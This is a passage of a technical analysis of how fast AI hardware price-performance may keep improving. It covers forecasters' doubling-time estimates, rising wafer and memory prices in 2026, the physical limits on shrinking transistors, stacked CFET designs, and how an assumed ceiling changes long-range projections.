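If forecasters applied a growth rate to an old price, their doubling time of 4.1 years could still be right even though their starting point was wrong. But their 2050 forecast of about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar now looks very low, at less than 14 times Epoch AI's 2023 figure. Hardware would reach that level around 2030 if price-performance doubled every 1.7 years, and in the early 2030s if it doubled every 2.5 years. Price-performance would have to double only about every seven years from the correct starting point for the 2050 forecast to come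 true. I would therefore treat the 4.1 years as a record of what thoughtful outsiders believed in 2022 and give it little weight as a measurement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. A companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 percent. The article does not score forecasts of the price of computation, so the comparison with Epoch AI's figure remains the most direct test.

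Superforecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so these results don't show that they are pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture about 30 times as much as the machines actually did. A greater concern for the price forecast is that individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts did much better, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule.

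Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *What will be the average top price performance*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 111 people predicted how much graphics performance per dollar the best available GPU would offer, measured by the G3D Mark benchmark. Their median forecast was 63.9 points per dollar, and the result was 40.8. Graphics benchmarks are a poor guide to AI training performance, but the miss shows that GPU performance per dollar can improve less than forecasters expect.

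### Transistor counts since 1975

Slower growth in transistor counts is a more direct reason to expect slow doubling. In October 2026, Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use and efficiency of computers, published a graph of transistor counts for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. It shows the geometric mean number of transistors per chip for each year from 1975 to 2025, a straight-line fit to the logarithms of those means, and a line for doubling every two years. Koomey concludes in *What's next for computing?* (2026) that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

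The data come from a processor database that Koomey's firm has been building with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT says it covers CPUs, GPUs and other specialised chips from around the world, and originally planned to launch it by early 2025. Koomey said the CPU and GPU data would be officially released in November 2026.

Koomey's post gives no doubling time for the fitted line, and over 50 years even a small difference in the rate becomes visible. Doubling every two years multiplies the count by 2²⁵, or about 34 million. If doubling took 2.2 years, the final count would be just over a fifth of that. A chart can therefore show a clear departure from Moore's law even when the doubling time is nowhere near three years. An average over all CPUs also gives small, cheap processors the same weight as the largest ones, so a change in the mix of products can slow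 the average's growth.

The main objection is that CPUs are a poor guide to AI chips. A CPU devotes much of its area to running a few varied tasks quickly, while a GPU can use extra transistors to do more of the same arithmetic at once. GPU designers have also reduced the resources each operation needs by adding circuits for short number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacenter chips doubled every 1.43 years, a rate nobody could have predicted from CPU transistor counts, which also omit price.

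This objection is stronger for the past than for the future. CPUs and GPUs depend on the same manufacturing technology, and in slides from January 2026 the computer architect John Hennessy noted that the time between nodes is increasing (Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*). If new transistors arrive more slowly, GPU designers will have to find more of their gains elsewhere. Koomey thinks large improvements are still possible through software, system design and even smaller switches, but that they will require changes in technology, organisation and business models.

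### Factories, wafers and the cost of a transistor

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. The cost of a transistor is

**cost per transistor = cost per wafer / working transistors per wafer**

For decades, the number of transistors on a wafer doubled with each generation while the cost of the wafer rose much less, but that is no longer true. If a new node fits 40 percent more transistors on a wafer that costs 50 percent more, each transistor costs about 7 percent more.

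Factories are a large part of the cost of a wafer. A $20 billion factory that made 50,000 wafers a month for five years would produce three million in all, so the factory would add almost $6,700 to the cost of each wafer, before materials, electricity and staff. If the next factory costs twice as much and makes the same number of wafers, the factory cost per wafer doubles too.

Figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies suggest that the cost of a transistor has been rising. According to Sarah Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*, it stopped falling in 2011 at the 28 nm node, and by the 3 nm node it had returned to its level of around 2005. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes the cost as levelling off rather than rising, but in both accounts the long decline ended more than a decade ago.

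This has shown up surprisingly little in the price of AI computation. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, 16-bit speed per dollar improved more than a hundredfold between 2011 and 2025. The arrival of 16-bit support and tensor cores accounts for roughly a factor of ten, which leaves about another factor of ten to explain. Better designs probably supplied much of it, and the consultancy's estimates may also be too high. Either way, a 2011 forecast of GPU prices based on the cost of a transistor would have been badly wrong. Those who expect slow doubling can still answer that the industry has now used up some of the gains that offset the cost of transistors.

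Wafer prices have continued to rise in 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, reportedly plans increases of 5 to 10 percent on all its advanced nodes, which make up 74 percent of its wafer business (Uko (2026), in *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'*). *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) gives the same range for 2027, plus a premium of 10 to 15 percent for customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they first ordered.

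Strong demand explains part of the rise in wafer prices. TSMC had expanded its 3 nm capacity to at least 160,000 wafers a month by the second quarter and still could not meet its orders, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). In November, Taiwanese chip designers began receiving notices of further price increases, which should take effect in early 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). TSMC's finance chief has also blamed inflation, but ruled out sudden "fourfold, fivefold" rises, as Ana Maria Constantin reported in *TSMC does not rule out price rises* (2026).

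The effect of rising AI chip prices depends mainly on whether they keep rising. The table starts from Epoch AI's growth rate of 49 percent a year and adds a price increase beyond any already in that trend.

| Extra rise in chip prices | Delay if it happens once | Doubling time if it happens every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 months | 2.0 years |
| 10% | 3 months | 2.3 years |
| 18% | 5 months | 3.0 years |
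| 25% | 7 months | 3.9 years |

A single price increase, even a large one, delays buyers' progress by a few months. Chip prices would have to rise an extra 18 percent every year, or more than fivefold over a decade, to lengthen the doubling time from 1.7 years to three.

Wafers are also only part of what a buyer pays for. Nvidia's production costs in the year to January 2024 were about 27 cents per dollar of revenue. Even if all of that had gone on wafers, a 25 percent rise in wafer prices would have raised Nvidia's prices by only about 7 percent, if Nvidia passed on exactly the extra cost. Companies with thinner margins have less room to absorb higher costs, and a seller with more orders than it can fill has little reason to absorb them.

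### More researchers for each doubling

One team in the tournament argued that engineers make the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder. The best-known evidence for this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which estimates that doubling the density of transistors takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Moore's law continued because companies kept hiring more researchers.

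The estimate gives a rough idea of how much doubling would slow if research effort stopped growing. Effort rose 18-fold over about 43 years, or 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would take 14 percent longer than the last. A two-year doubling time would lengthen to three years after about seven years (three doublings), and to four years after roughly 13 years. This calculation assumes flat research budgets and a continuation of the historical pattern, but no physical limit.

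Research budgets are not flat at the moment, however. Sales of AI chips are growing fast, so Nvidia and its rivals have both the money and the incentive to hire more researchers. But budgets cannot outgrow the economy forever, so this objection is stronger for the next decade than for the period to 2050. Companies can also move researchers away from transistor density, which Bloom and his co-authors measured, if it becomes too expensive to improve. Those researchers could work instead on chip design or on packaging, which joins several chips into one product.

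AI could also do some of the research. One tournament team mentioned that advanced AI might lower hardware prices unpredictably. If AI systems can replace a growing share of chip designers and process engineers, research effort could keep rising without more people, and the calculation above would no longer apply. Factories would still need time to build and test the new designs.

### The memory shortage of 2026

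AI chips need a lot of memory close to the processor. Most use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips to move data faster. In an article from before the shortage, Sarah Constantin put the price of the most advanced kind at $120 a gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory.

Memory became scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2026) lists an article by the chip-research firm whose title calls the shortage "once-in-four-decades".

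Memory affects the price of an AI chip more than wafers do. In a collection of posts headed *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52 percent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. At that share, doubling memory prices would raise component costs by 63 percent. If chip companies kept the same percentage margin, chip prices would also rise 63 percent, and buyers would lose almost 15 months of progress at a 1.7-year doubling time. If companies passed on only the extra cost, and components made up 27 percent of the price, chip prices would rise about 17 percent and buyers would lose five months.

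Shortages usually pass because high prices encourage manufacturers to build more capacity, and prices tend to fall once it opens. The component in short supply can also change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory held back AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processor chips did not. By June 2026, 3 nm wafers were also in short supply. A series of shortages could keep prices high for longer than any single one, but the shortages would have to keep getting worse to slow the trend permanently.

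The effect on price-performance is not yet clear. On 5 November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) still estimated growth at 49 percent a year, but that estimate only includes purchases through the end of 2025. Data that include 2026 may well show slower growth, followed by unusually fast growth when memory prices fall. But memory's share of component spending was already rising before 2026, so some of the extra cost probably comes from chips that carry more memory. Buyers will keep paying for that memory after the shortage ends.

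## How much smaller transistors can get

If transistors are about to stop shrinking, forecasters who expect fast doubling need some other source of gains. The names of manufacturing nodes make the end of shrinking look very close. Factories already produce "2 nm" chips, and *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) describes plans from imec, a Belgian microelectronics institute, that extend to a "0.3 nm" node. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats about every 0.5 nm, so a part 0.3 nm wide would be smaller than one repeat.

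### Node names and real dimensions

Two other measurements describe how tightly a chip packs its transistors. The gate spacing is the distance from the centre of one transistor's gate to the centre of the next. The cell height is the length, at right angles to the gate spacing, of the rectangle that a simple logic gate occupies on the chip's surface. Their product is an area, and logic density rises as that area shrinks.

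The table gives both numbers for imec's roadmap, which its chief executive presented in May 2026. The first row comes from *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), and the others come from TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two dimensions.

| Node name | Year | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density (2026 = 1) |
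|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2 nm" (N2) | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| "1.4 nm" (A14) | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| "0.5 nm" (A5) | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| "0.3 nm" (A3) | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

The number in the name falls almost sevenfold over these 12 years, while the gate spacing falls by less than a fifth. From about 2030 to 2036 the gate spacing doesn't change. Most of the extra density comes from shorter cells, which depend on better layouts and new transistor designs.

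A 3.2-fold gain is 1.7 doublings, so even imec, an institute whose business is making chips denser, expects logic density to double only about every seven years. That is far slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

Imec's projected dates have also slipped. Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age* describes an earlier version of the roadmap that placed the "0.2 nm" node in 2036, but the 2026 version places it around 2041. Wccftech's timetable puts the "0.3 nm" node in 2040, which would lengthen the doubling time to about eight years.

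Today's transistors are much bigger than the names of their manufacturing processes suggest. According to ServeTheHome's *IBM Outlines Sub-1nm Nanostack Transistor Technology*, 2 nm manufacturing processes fit roughly 230 to 310 million transistors into a square millimetre. On average, each transistor therefore takes up the area of a square 57 to 66 nm on a side, including its share of the wiring and empty space.

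### Tunnelling through thin barriers

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* lists published limits on transistor size that range from 0.5 to 3 nm, but they apply to different parts. The lowest is the repeat distance of the silicon crystal, and no silicon gate can be shorter than this. The highest is an estimate of the shortest practical gate in a silicon chip. The paper also lists limits of 0.7 nm for the thickness of the channel, where the current flows, and 1.3 nm for the insulator that separates the gate from the channel.

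Several of these limits come from quantum tunnelling. The leakage that ended Dennard scaling consists of electrons with enough energy to get over a barrier. An electron without enough energy can still turn up on the far side if the barrier is thin, because its position is spread out like a wave. The fraction that gets through is roughly

**exp(−2d√(2mφ) / ħ)**

where d is the thickness of the barrier, φ is its height above the electron's energy, m is the electron's effective mass in the material, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Because d is in the exponent, a small reduction in thickness causes a large increase in leakage.

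Chipmakers long made the gate insulator from silicon dioxide, which has a barrier of about 3.1 electronvolts and gives electrons an effective mass about 0.4 times that of a free electron. With those values, leakage rises about tenfold for every 0.2 nm of insulator removed. The 1.3 nm limit in Epoch AI's list dates from 2000 and applies to this material. It consists of 0.7 nm for an ideal barrier plus at least 0.6 nm for the roughness of the insulator's two surfaces.

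The industry got past that limit by replacing the silicon dioxide insulator with hafnium oxide. A gate acts on the channel through hafnium oxide about as strongly as through a layer of silicon dioxide a fifth as thick. Manufacturers could therefore make the insulator thicker, which blocks tunnelling, without weakening the gate. This is a good reason to check whether a published limit applies to all transistors or only to those being built at the time.

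Tunnelling along the channel is harder to avoid. When a transistor is off, the channel itself is the barrier between source and drain, so the barrier's thickness in the formula is roughly the length of the gate. If the barrier is 0.3 electronvolts high, about one electron in 100,000 has enough energy to get over it at room temperature. With an effective mass 0.2 times that of a free electron, the fraction that tunnels through exceeds this when the gate is shorter than about 5 nm, and is roughly 60 times the thermal fraction at 3 nm. A real barrier isn't rectangular, so the exact crossover will differ, but the calculation shows why estimates cluster at a few nanometres. A channel material with a higher effective mass would lower the limit somewhat.

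### Losing control of a short channel

Silicon transistors run into another problem before their gates get that short. The voltage on the drain creates an electric field that reaches some distance into the channel. In a long channel the field affects only the end near the drain, but in a short one it lowers the barrier along the whole length, so the transistor leaks even when the gate voltage is set to turn it off.

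Engineers estimate the reach of the drain's field with a "natural length":

**λ = √(3 × channel thickness × insulator thickness / n)**

The 3 is the ratio of silicon's electrical permittivity to that of silicon dioxide, n is roughly the number of sides of the channel that the gate covers, and the insulator thickness is expressed as the equivalent thickness of silicon dioxide. As a rule of thumb, the gate has to be at least five times as long as λ.

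With a channel 5 nm thick and an insulator equivalent to 1 nm, a gate on one side would have to be about 19 nm long. Covering three sides reduces this to 11 nm, and covering all four reduces it to about 10 nm. This explains why manufacturers have worked so hard to wrap the gate around the channel. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* gives the same reason for the newest design, in which the gate completely surrounds the channel and controls it even when it is short.

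Once the gate covers every side, the main remaining option is a thinner channel. By the same formula, a 5 nm gate needs a channel only 1.3 nm thick, or about four atoms.

### Random variation in very small parts

A channel four atoms thick is difficult to make billions of times without mistakes. One source of variation is the impurity atoms in the silicon, which land at random. The number in a given volume therefore varies by about the square root of the average. If channels average 300 impurity atoms, the count typically varies by about 17, or 6 percent.

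At the same concentration of impurities, one atom per 1,000 cubic nanometres, a channel 15 nm long, 20 nm wide and 5 nm thick holds an average of 1.5 impurity atoms. About 22 percent of such channels would have none and 19 percent would have three or more, so their threshold voltages would differ widely. Modern designs largely avoid this by leaving impurities out of the channel and using the gate's metal and insulator to set the threshold.

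Variation in thickness is harder to deal with because it changes the threshold voltage. The minimum energy of an electron confined to a sheet rises as the sheet gets thinner, in proportion to the inverse square of the thickness. If we treat the sheet as a box that electrons cannot leave, losing one layer of atoms from a sheet 5 nm thick raises the threshold by about 2 millivolts. Losing one layer from a 2 nm sheet raises it by about 45 millivolts, enough to change leakage almost sixfold if the gate has ideal control of the channel. The box model exaggerates the effect a little, but variation still becomes a serious problem for silicon sheets around 2 nm thick.

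Some materials naturally form flat sheets a few atoms thick, which removes most of this variation. The thinnest channel in Epoch AI's list is a single layer of molybdenum disulphide about 0.6 nm thick. Imec, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, have built such "2D" transistors on a full-sized wafer with standard production tools. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that the transistors had gates 28 nm long and a gate spacing of 50 nm, and that 94 percent of them worked.

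Those dimensions are no smaller than what factories already achieve in silicon, so the result is progress in manufacturing more than in size. The yield would also have to be much higher for commercial chips, which have tens of billions of transistors. If each transistor has a 94 percent chance of working, a logic gate with four of them has a 78 percent chance.

### The limits of printing

Manufacturers print a chip's pattern by shining light through or off a template onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest detail a machine can print in one exposure is

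**resolution = k × wavelength / numerical aperture**

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a range of angles the optics collect, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25 for repeating lines. Resolution here means half the spacing between neighbouring lines.

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The standard machines have an aperture of 0.33 and a resolution of 13 nm, and the newer "High-NA" machines have an aperture of 0.55 and a resolution of 8 nm. k is about 0.32 for both. ASML has proposed an aperture of 0.75 for a later generation, which would give a resolution of nearly 6 nm at the same k.

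Printing limits the spacing of wires before it limits the spacing of gates, since gates 39 nm apart are much easier to print. In imec's roadmap, the closest wires are 22 nm apart in 2026 and 12 to 16 nm apart at the "0.3 nm" node. Printing them requires a resolution of half the spacing, which is 11 nm in 2026 and 6 to 8 nm at the later node. A standard machine cannot print at 11 nm in one exposure, and a High-NA machine can only just print at 8 nm. TrendForce notes that the "0.3 nm" node may need machines with a numerical aperture of 0.75.

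Manufacturers can print patterns finer than the formula's limit by splitting them across several exposures. Each extra exposure adds time and another chance of misalignment, so the resolution limit depends partly on cost.

Light also adds randomness. A typical EUV exposure of 30 millijoules per square centimetre delivers about 20 photons to each square nanometre. The number of photons varies by less than 2 percent over a patch 13 nm across, but by more than 20 percent over a single square nanometre at the edge of a line, so the edge comes out ragged. A higher dose makes edges smoother, but the machine then prints fewer wafers an hour.

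### Raising density without shorter gates

Shrinking the gate to the 3 nm limit and changing nothing else would only double the density of the 2D transistors that James describes. Their 28 nm gate leaves 22 nm of each 50 nm interval for electrical contacts and insulation, so a 3 nm gate would still need a 25 nm interval. The industry has therefore spent the past 15 years mostly on changing the shape of the transistor and the layout around it.

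Early transistors were flat, with the gate lying on top of the channel. In a FinFET, which took over in the 2010s, the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate covers its top and both sides. A taller fin carries more current without taking up more of the chip's surface. In a gate-all-around transistor, the newest design in mass production, the channel is a stack of horizontal sheets with the gate wrapped around each one. Designers can make the sheets wider for speed or narrower to save power and space.

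Designers need less space for each logic gate when the transistor's gate controls the channel better. Engineers measure the height of a cell in tracks, the parallel wires that fit across it. A cell at the "2 nm" node has six tracks spaced 22 nm apart, so it is 132 nm high, as shown in the table. Imec expects 5.5 tracks at the next two nodes and 4.5 at the "0.7 nm" node.

Moving the power supply to the back of the chip also helps. Power wires normally share the front with signal wires, and electricity may pass through 15 or more layers of metal to reach a transistor. Wires on the back take a shorter route and leave more room on the front. An imec director told eeNews Europe that changes to cells, planned together with the manufacturing process, have supplied a growing share of density gains since the 7 nm node.

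### Stacked transistors

The largest step on imec's roadmap is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, which stacks the two opposite types of transistor that currently sit side by side in a CMOS logic gate. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* says this could reduce a cell to three tracks. According to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, Intel's experiments suggest that it would shrink logic circuits by 30 to 50 percent, which would increase density by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

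There are two ways to make a CFET. In the monolithic method, the factory carves both transistors from a single tall stack of layers in one sequence of steps, which is difficult because it involves working inside very deep, narrow structures. In the sequential method, the factory makes the two levels separately, which simplifies each step but means doing some of them twice. It also has to flip the wafer twice, which distorts the wafer and makes the two levels hard to align. Imec thinks the monolithic version is likely to reach production sooner unless alignment improves.

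In 2026 results from Imec, a new way of connecting the lower transistors from the back of the wafer raised the share that worked from 45 to 85 percent and increased their current fivefold. But this is still a laboratory result, and commercial chips need a far higher share to work. A chip with 100 billion transistors would have 100 faulty ones even if only one in a billion failed.

The expected date for CFETs has slipped repeatedly. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes an earlier plan in which they would arrive in 2028. By mid-2026 imec was suggesting they would arrive with the "0.7 nm" node, around 2033. In November 2026 its chief executive said that commercial use would have to wait for the "0.5 nm" node in 2036, according to 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a Chinese news report. No manufacturer has announced a date for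 mass production.

imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* explains that cells for the later "0.3 nm" node will also need a more effective gate shape and more ways to increase the current. One way is to align each channel with a different direction in the crystal, which raised the current by up to 20 percent in imec's study.

IBM (2026) is more optimistic about timing. In June 2026, it announced a stacked design called nanostack and said it could enter production in as little as five years. ServeTheHome finds the design similar to imec's sequential CFET, though IBM avoids that term. IBM makes the two types of transistor on separate wafers, bonds the wafers together with a very thin insulator, and offsets the upper transistors slightly from the lower ones. Using separate wafers lets IBM choose the best material for each type.

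IBM calls this a "0.7 nm" technology. IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* at one point describes it as 0.7 nm wide, but later explains that the name refers to a generation of manufacturing. The sheets that carry the current are about 5 nm (15 atoms) thick and about 9 nm apart.

Nanostack would fit nearly 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip, almost twice as many as the 2 nm technology IBM presented in 2021. That is a modest gain for the time it took. So far, IBM has shown that it can bond the layers and that an inverter, the simplest logic gate, works. TSMC has demonstrated a CFET circuit with about 1,000 transistors. In October, IBM (2026) announced research with Siemens on the software for designing and manufacturing nanostack chips.

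IBM also estimates that an AI chip built this way could perform 9,000 trillion operations per second, six times as many as current chips. IBM projects at most twice as many transistors running 50 percent faster, which would give only a threefold gain. The rest may come from comparing nanostack with chips made on nodes older than 2 nm. IBM's comparison also leaves out price.

For price-performance, the cost of stacking matters as much as density. Nanostack starts with two wafers and adds a bonding step. Some steps on each wafer are simpler, so the cost may not double, but doubling the density is unlikely to halve the cost per transistor.

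### Logic has improved faster than memory

A chip's overall density also depends on its memory. Processors keep data they need immediately in SRAM (static random-access memory), which is made of ordinary transistors on the same chip, usually six per bit. AI chips use a lot of it because fetching data from separate memory chips takes much longer.

SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. According to ServeTheHome, logic kept getting smaller in the last FinFET generations but SRAM cells did not. Designers had already packed the cells about as tightly as the manufacturing rules allowed. The transistors in a cell also have to match closely for it to hold its bit reliably, which makes SRAM especially sensitive to random variation.

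The newest nodes bring a small recovery. TSMC's 2 nm process and Intel's competing 18A both reach about 38 million bits per square millimetre, an improvement of just under 20 percent. The density of whole chips has grown somewhat faster, but still slowly. By the end of 2025, the densest chips on TSMC's 3 nm node had about 35 percent more transistors per square millimetre than Apple's M1, a 5 nm chip from 2020. At that rate, density doubles every 11 or 12 years. This comparison is harsh because the M1 was unusually dense for its time and no 2 nm products were on sale yet.

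When SRAM doesn't shrink, a chip's overall density rises less than the density of its logic. Suppose half of a chip's area is logic and half is SRAM. If logic density doubles and SRAM density stays the same, the chip shrinks by a quarter, so its overall density rises 1.33-fold. If SRAM density also rises by 20 percent, overall density rises 1.5-fold.

Stacked transistors would also shrink SRAM. IBM reports a 40 percent reduction in the size of an SRAM cell with nanostack, which would fit 1.7 times as many bits into the same area. Imec expects CFETs to shrink SRAM by more than 40 percent compared with the gate-all-around transistors of the "1.4 nm" node. These would be the largest improvements in many years, but they are one-time gains from adding a second level. Neither will reach customers before the 2030s.

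### Saturation in 2028 or a hundredfold more room

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a forecast by experts from across the chip industry, has long warned that shrinking is nearly over. As Epoch AI quotes it, the 2022 edition expected the scaling of "ground rules" (the minimum widths and spacings that a manufacturer allows) to "slow down and saturate around 2028". Epoch AI also cites a much more hopeful 2021 estimate by the writer Veedrac, who argued that transistor density could still improve 20- to 100-fold.

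These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Veedrac took the lower figure from the IRDS. The dimensions the IRDS planned for 2028 implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's GPUs of the time had around 50 million, so their density could increase 20-fold before shrinking ended, as the IRDS forecast it would. The IRDS forecast that the industry would then continue by building upwards.

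The 100-fold figure is instead an estimate of how many fewer atoms each transistor could take up in a stack of chips. Veedrac imagined a block of 100 chip layers, each 40 micrometres thick with a billion transistors per square millimetre. Almost all of that thickness is plain silicon, so the block would contain about two billion atoms for every transistor. A transistor at that density occupies a square about 120 atoms on a side. If it were only as tall as it is wide, and wiring and power took up ten times its volume, it would need about 20 million atoms, a hundredth as many.

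So the factor of 100 is an improvement over a hypothetical stack that is already far beyond current chips. It shows that a great deal of space is unused in three dimensions, but Veedrac said it was unclear which technology could fill it. Removing the heat from such a block would also be difficult, though Veedrac thought liquid flowing through channels in the chip could do it.

Veedrac was optimistic mainly because of the historical record. Transistor density had increased more than 30 million-fold in 50 years, even though experts had been predicting the end of the trend for at least 20 years. Density had risen about 300-fold since one such warning around the turn of the century. But Veedrac added that Moore's law would end at some point, and might end suddenly, as Dennard scaling had.

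Four years later, in late 2025, Veedrac reviewed the estimate and found that density had improved strikingly little. The evidence was compatible with both views but favoured the view that Moore's law was in trouble. Veedrac had particularly underestimated how much SRAM would limit chips. Stacking was still too speculative to judge. Specialised circuits had made AI chips so much faster that it was impossible to tell how much transistor density had contributed.

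The IRDS also changed its forecast. It had originally expected half the spacing between the finest lines to reach 8 nm in 2028, but by the time of Veedrac's review it expected 8 nm in 2033 and 7 nm in 2034. The IRDS attributes the delay partly to better packaging and layouts, such as power wires on the back of the chip, which reduce the need for finer lines. Veedrac was unsure whether scaling had plateaued or engineers kept finding easier improvements. The distinction makes little difference to density forecasts, because both explanations mean slower shrinking and imec's roadmap already includes the easier improvements.

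Imec's figures also suggest that the 20-fold gain could come in roughly 2038. If the best density of 230 to 310 million transistors per square millimetre rises 3.2-fold by then, it will reach about 750 million to one billion. The upper end matches the density that Veedrac had read off the IRDS roadmap for 2028, ten years earlier. A 20-fold gain between 2021 and 2028 would have required density to double every 1.6 years, faster than the long-run trend. The same gain over the 17 years to 2038 requires a doubling about every four years. Real GPUs are less dense than the best that their process allows, so they will probably reach this density later.

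The room for shrinking that Veedrac identified therefore still seems to exist, but the industry is using it up much more slowly than in the past. Veedrac also concluded that having ten alternative technologies that might solve a problem is less reassuring than it seemed in 2021, because new nanotechnologies fail so often. Chipmakers usually adopted the most ordinary solutions available.

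## What a size limit does to fast and slow projections

If two forecasters accept the same physical limit, the one who expects faster growth must also expect it to end sooner. Cotra's ceiling is a million times the price-performance of 2020, or 19.9 doublings above it. At the 1.7 years per doubling that Epoch AI measured, price-performance would take 34 years to reach the ceiling, so growth would end in about 2054. At Cotra's own 2.5 years per doubling, it would take 50 years, until about 2070. At the 4.1 years that the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar derived from the superforecasters' answers, it would take 82 years, until about 2102.

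The table gives price-performance as a multiple of its 2020 level, assuming that growth continues at a constant rate and then stops dead.

| Year | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 59 | 16 | 5 |
| 2040 | 3,500 | 256 | 29 |
| 2050 | 205,000 | 4,100 | 160 |
| 2060 | 1,000,000 | 66,000 | 870 |
| 2070 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,700 |
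| 2080 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 25,000 |
| 2102 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The gap between the fastest and slowest projections grows until 2054, when they differ by a factor of more than 3,000. After that, the fast projection stays at the size limit while the slow one catches up. Disagreement about the doubling time therefore affects projections for the middle of the century but not the final level of computing power.

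This ceiling hardly matters for a 2040 forecast, because even the fast projection will be below 1 percent of it. A lower ceiling would matter much earlier. If price-performance could improve only 10,000-fold, the fast projection would stop rising in 2043, Cotra's in 2053 and the slow one in about 2074. In 2050 the fast projection would be only 2.4 times as high as Cotra's, compared with 50 times under the higher ceiling, and the slow projection would be unchanged.

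### Sudden and gradual stops

The flattening curve that Cotra used instead of a sudden stop is a logistic curve, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. On such a curve, growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached:

**growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − current level / ceiling)**

On a logistic curve, most of the slowdown comes in the last few doublings. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1 percent below its initial value. With Cotra's numbers, the logistic curve is almost identical to the constant-growth projection until about 2060. In 2070, when constant growth would hit the ceiling, the logistic curve is at half the ceiling. It passes 90 percent in 2078 and 99 percent in 2086.

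A different curve slows down much sooner. Suppose growth slows in proportion to the share of the *orders of magnitude* used up, so that after three of the six the doubling time has gone from 2.5 years to five. Statisticians call this a Gompertz curve. It starts at the same rate and approaches the same ceiling, but the path is very different:

| Year | Sudden stop | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
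| 2040 | 256 | 256 | 96 |
| 2050 | 4,100 | 4,100 | 520 |
| 2060 | 66,000 | 62,000 | 2,000 |
| 2070 | 1,000,000 | 510,000 | 6,300 |
| 2100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 62,000 |

The Gompertz version seems closer to how chipmakers have described their work, with each doubling harder than the last. By 2050 it is one-eighth of the logistic projection, although both use a 2.5-year doubling time and a millionfold ceiling. A forecast that gives only those two numbers therefore leaves out an important assumption, the shape of the curve.

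Past data cannot show which curve is right, or even where the ceiling is. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a mathematical paper on S-shaped curves, gives an example in which growth is perfectly exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical at first, so early measurements don't show which ceiling applies. If price-performance behaved like this, with a millionfold ceiling and a 2.5-year doubling time, the ceiling would have no effect on the data until about 2067.

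Even when the curve is logistic, its ceiling is hard to estimate early. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that some specialists don't trust any estimate made before the curve's midpoint. Fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow, so the review advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Forecasters need evidence besides the trend to estimate where chips will stop improving.

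### Epoch AI's model of GPU speed

In 2022, Epoch AI tried to get that evidence from the size of atoms. Its model relates a GPU's speed to its physical features and extends the trends in those features until they reach a limit. The data cover 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Speed here means theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, excluding tensor cores.

Epoch AI started with 21 features that might predict speed. It dropped those only weakly correlated with speed and those that did not change steadily over time. It then dropped features with no separate causal role, such as transistor count, which it treated as a consequence of smaller transistors. The six that remained were the number of cores (the small arithmetic units that a GPU contains by the thousand), the node, the clock speed, and three properties of the memory.

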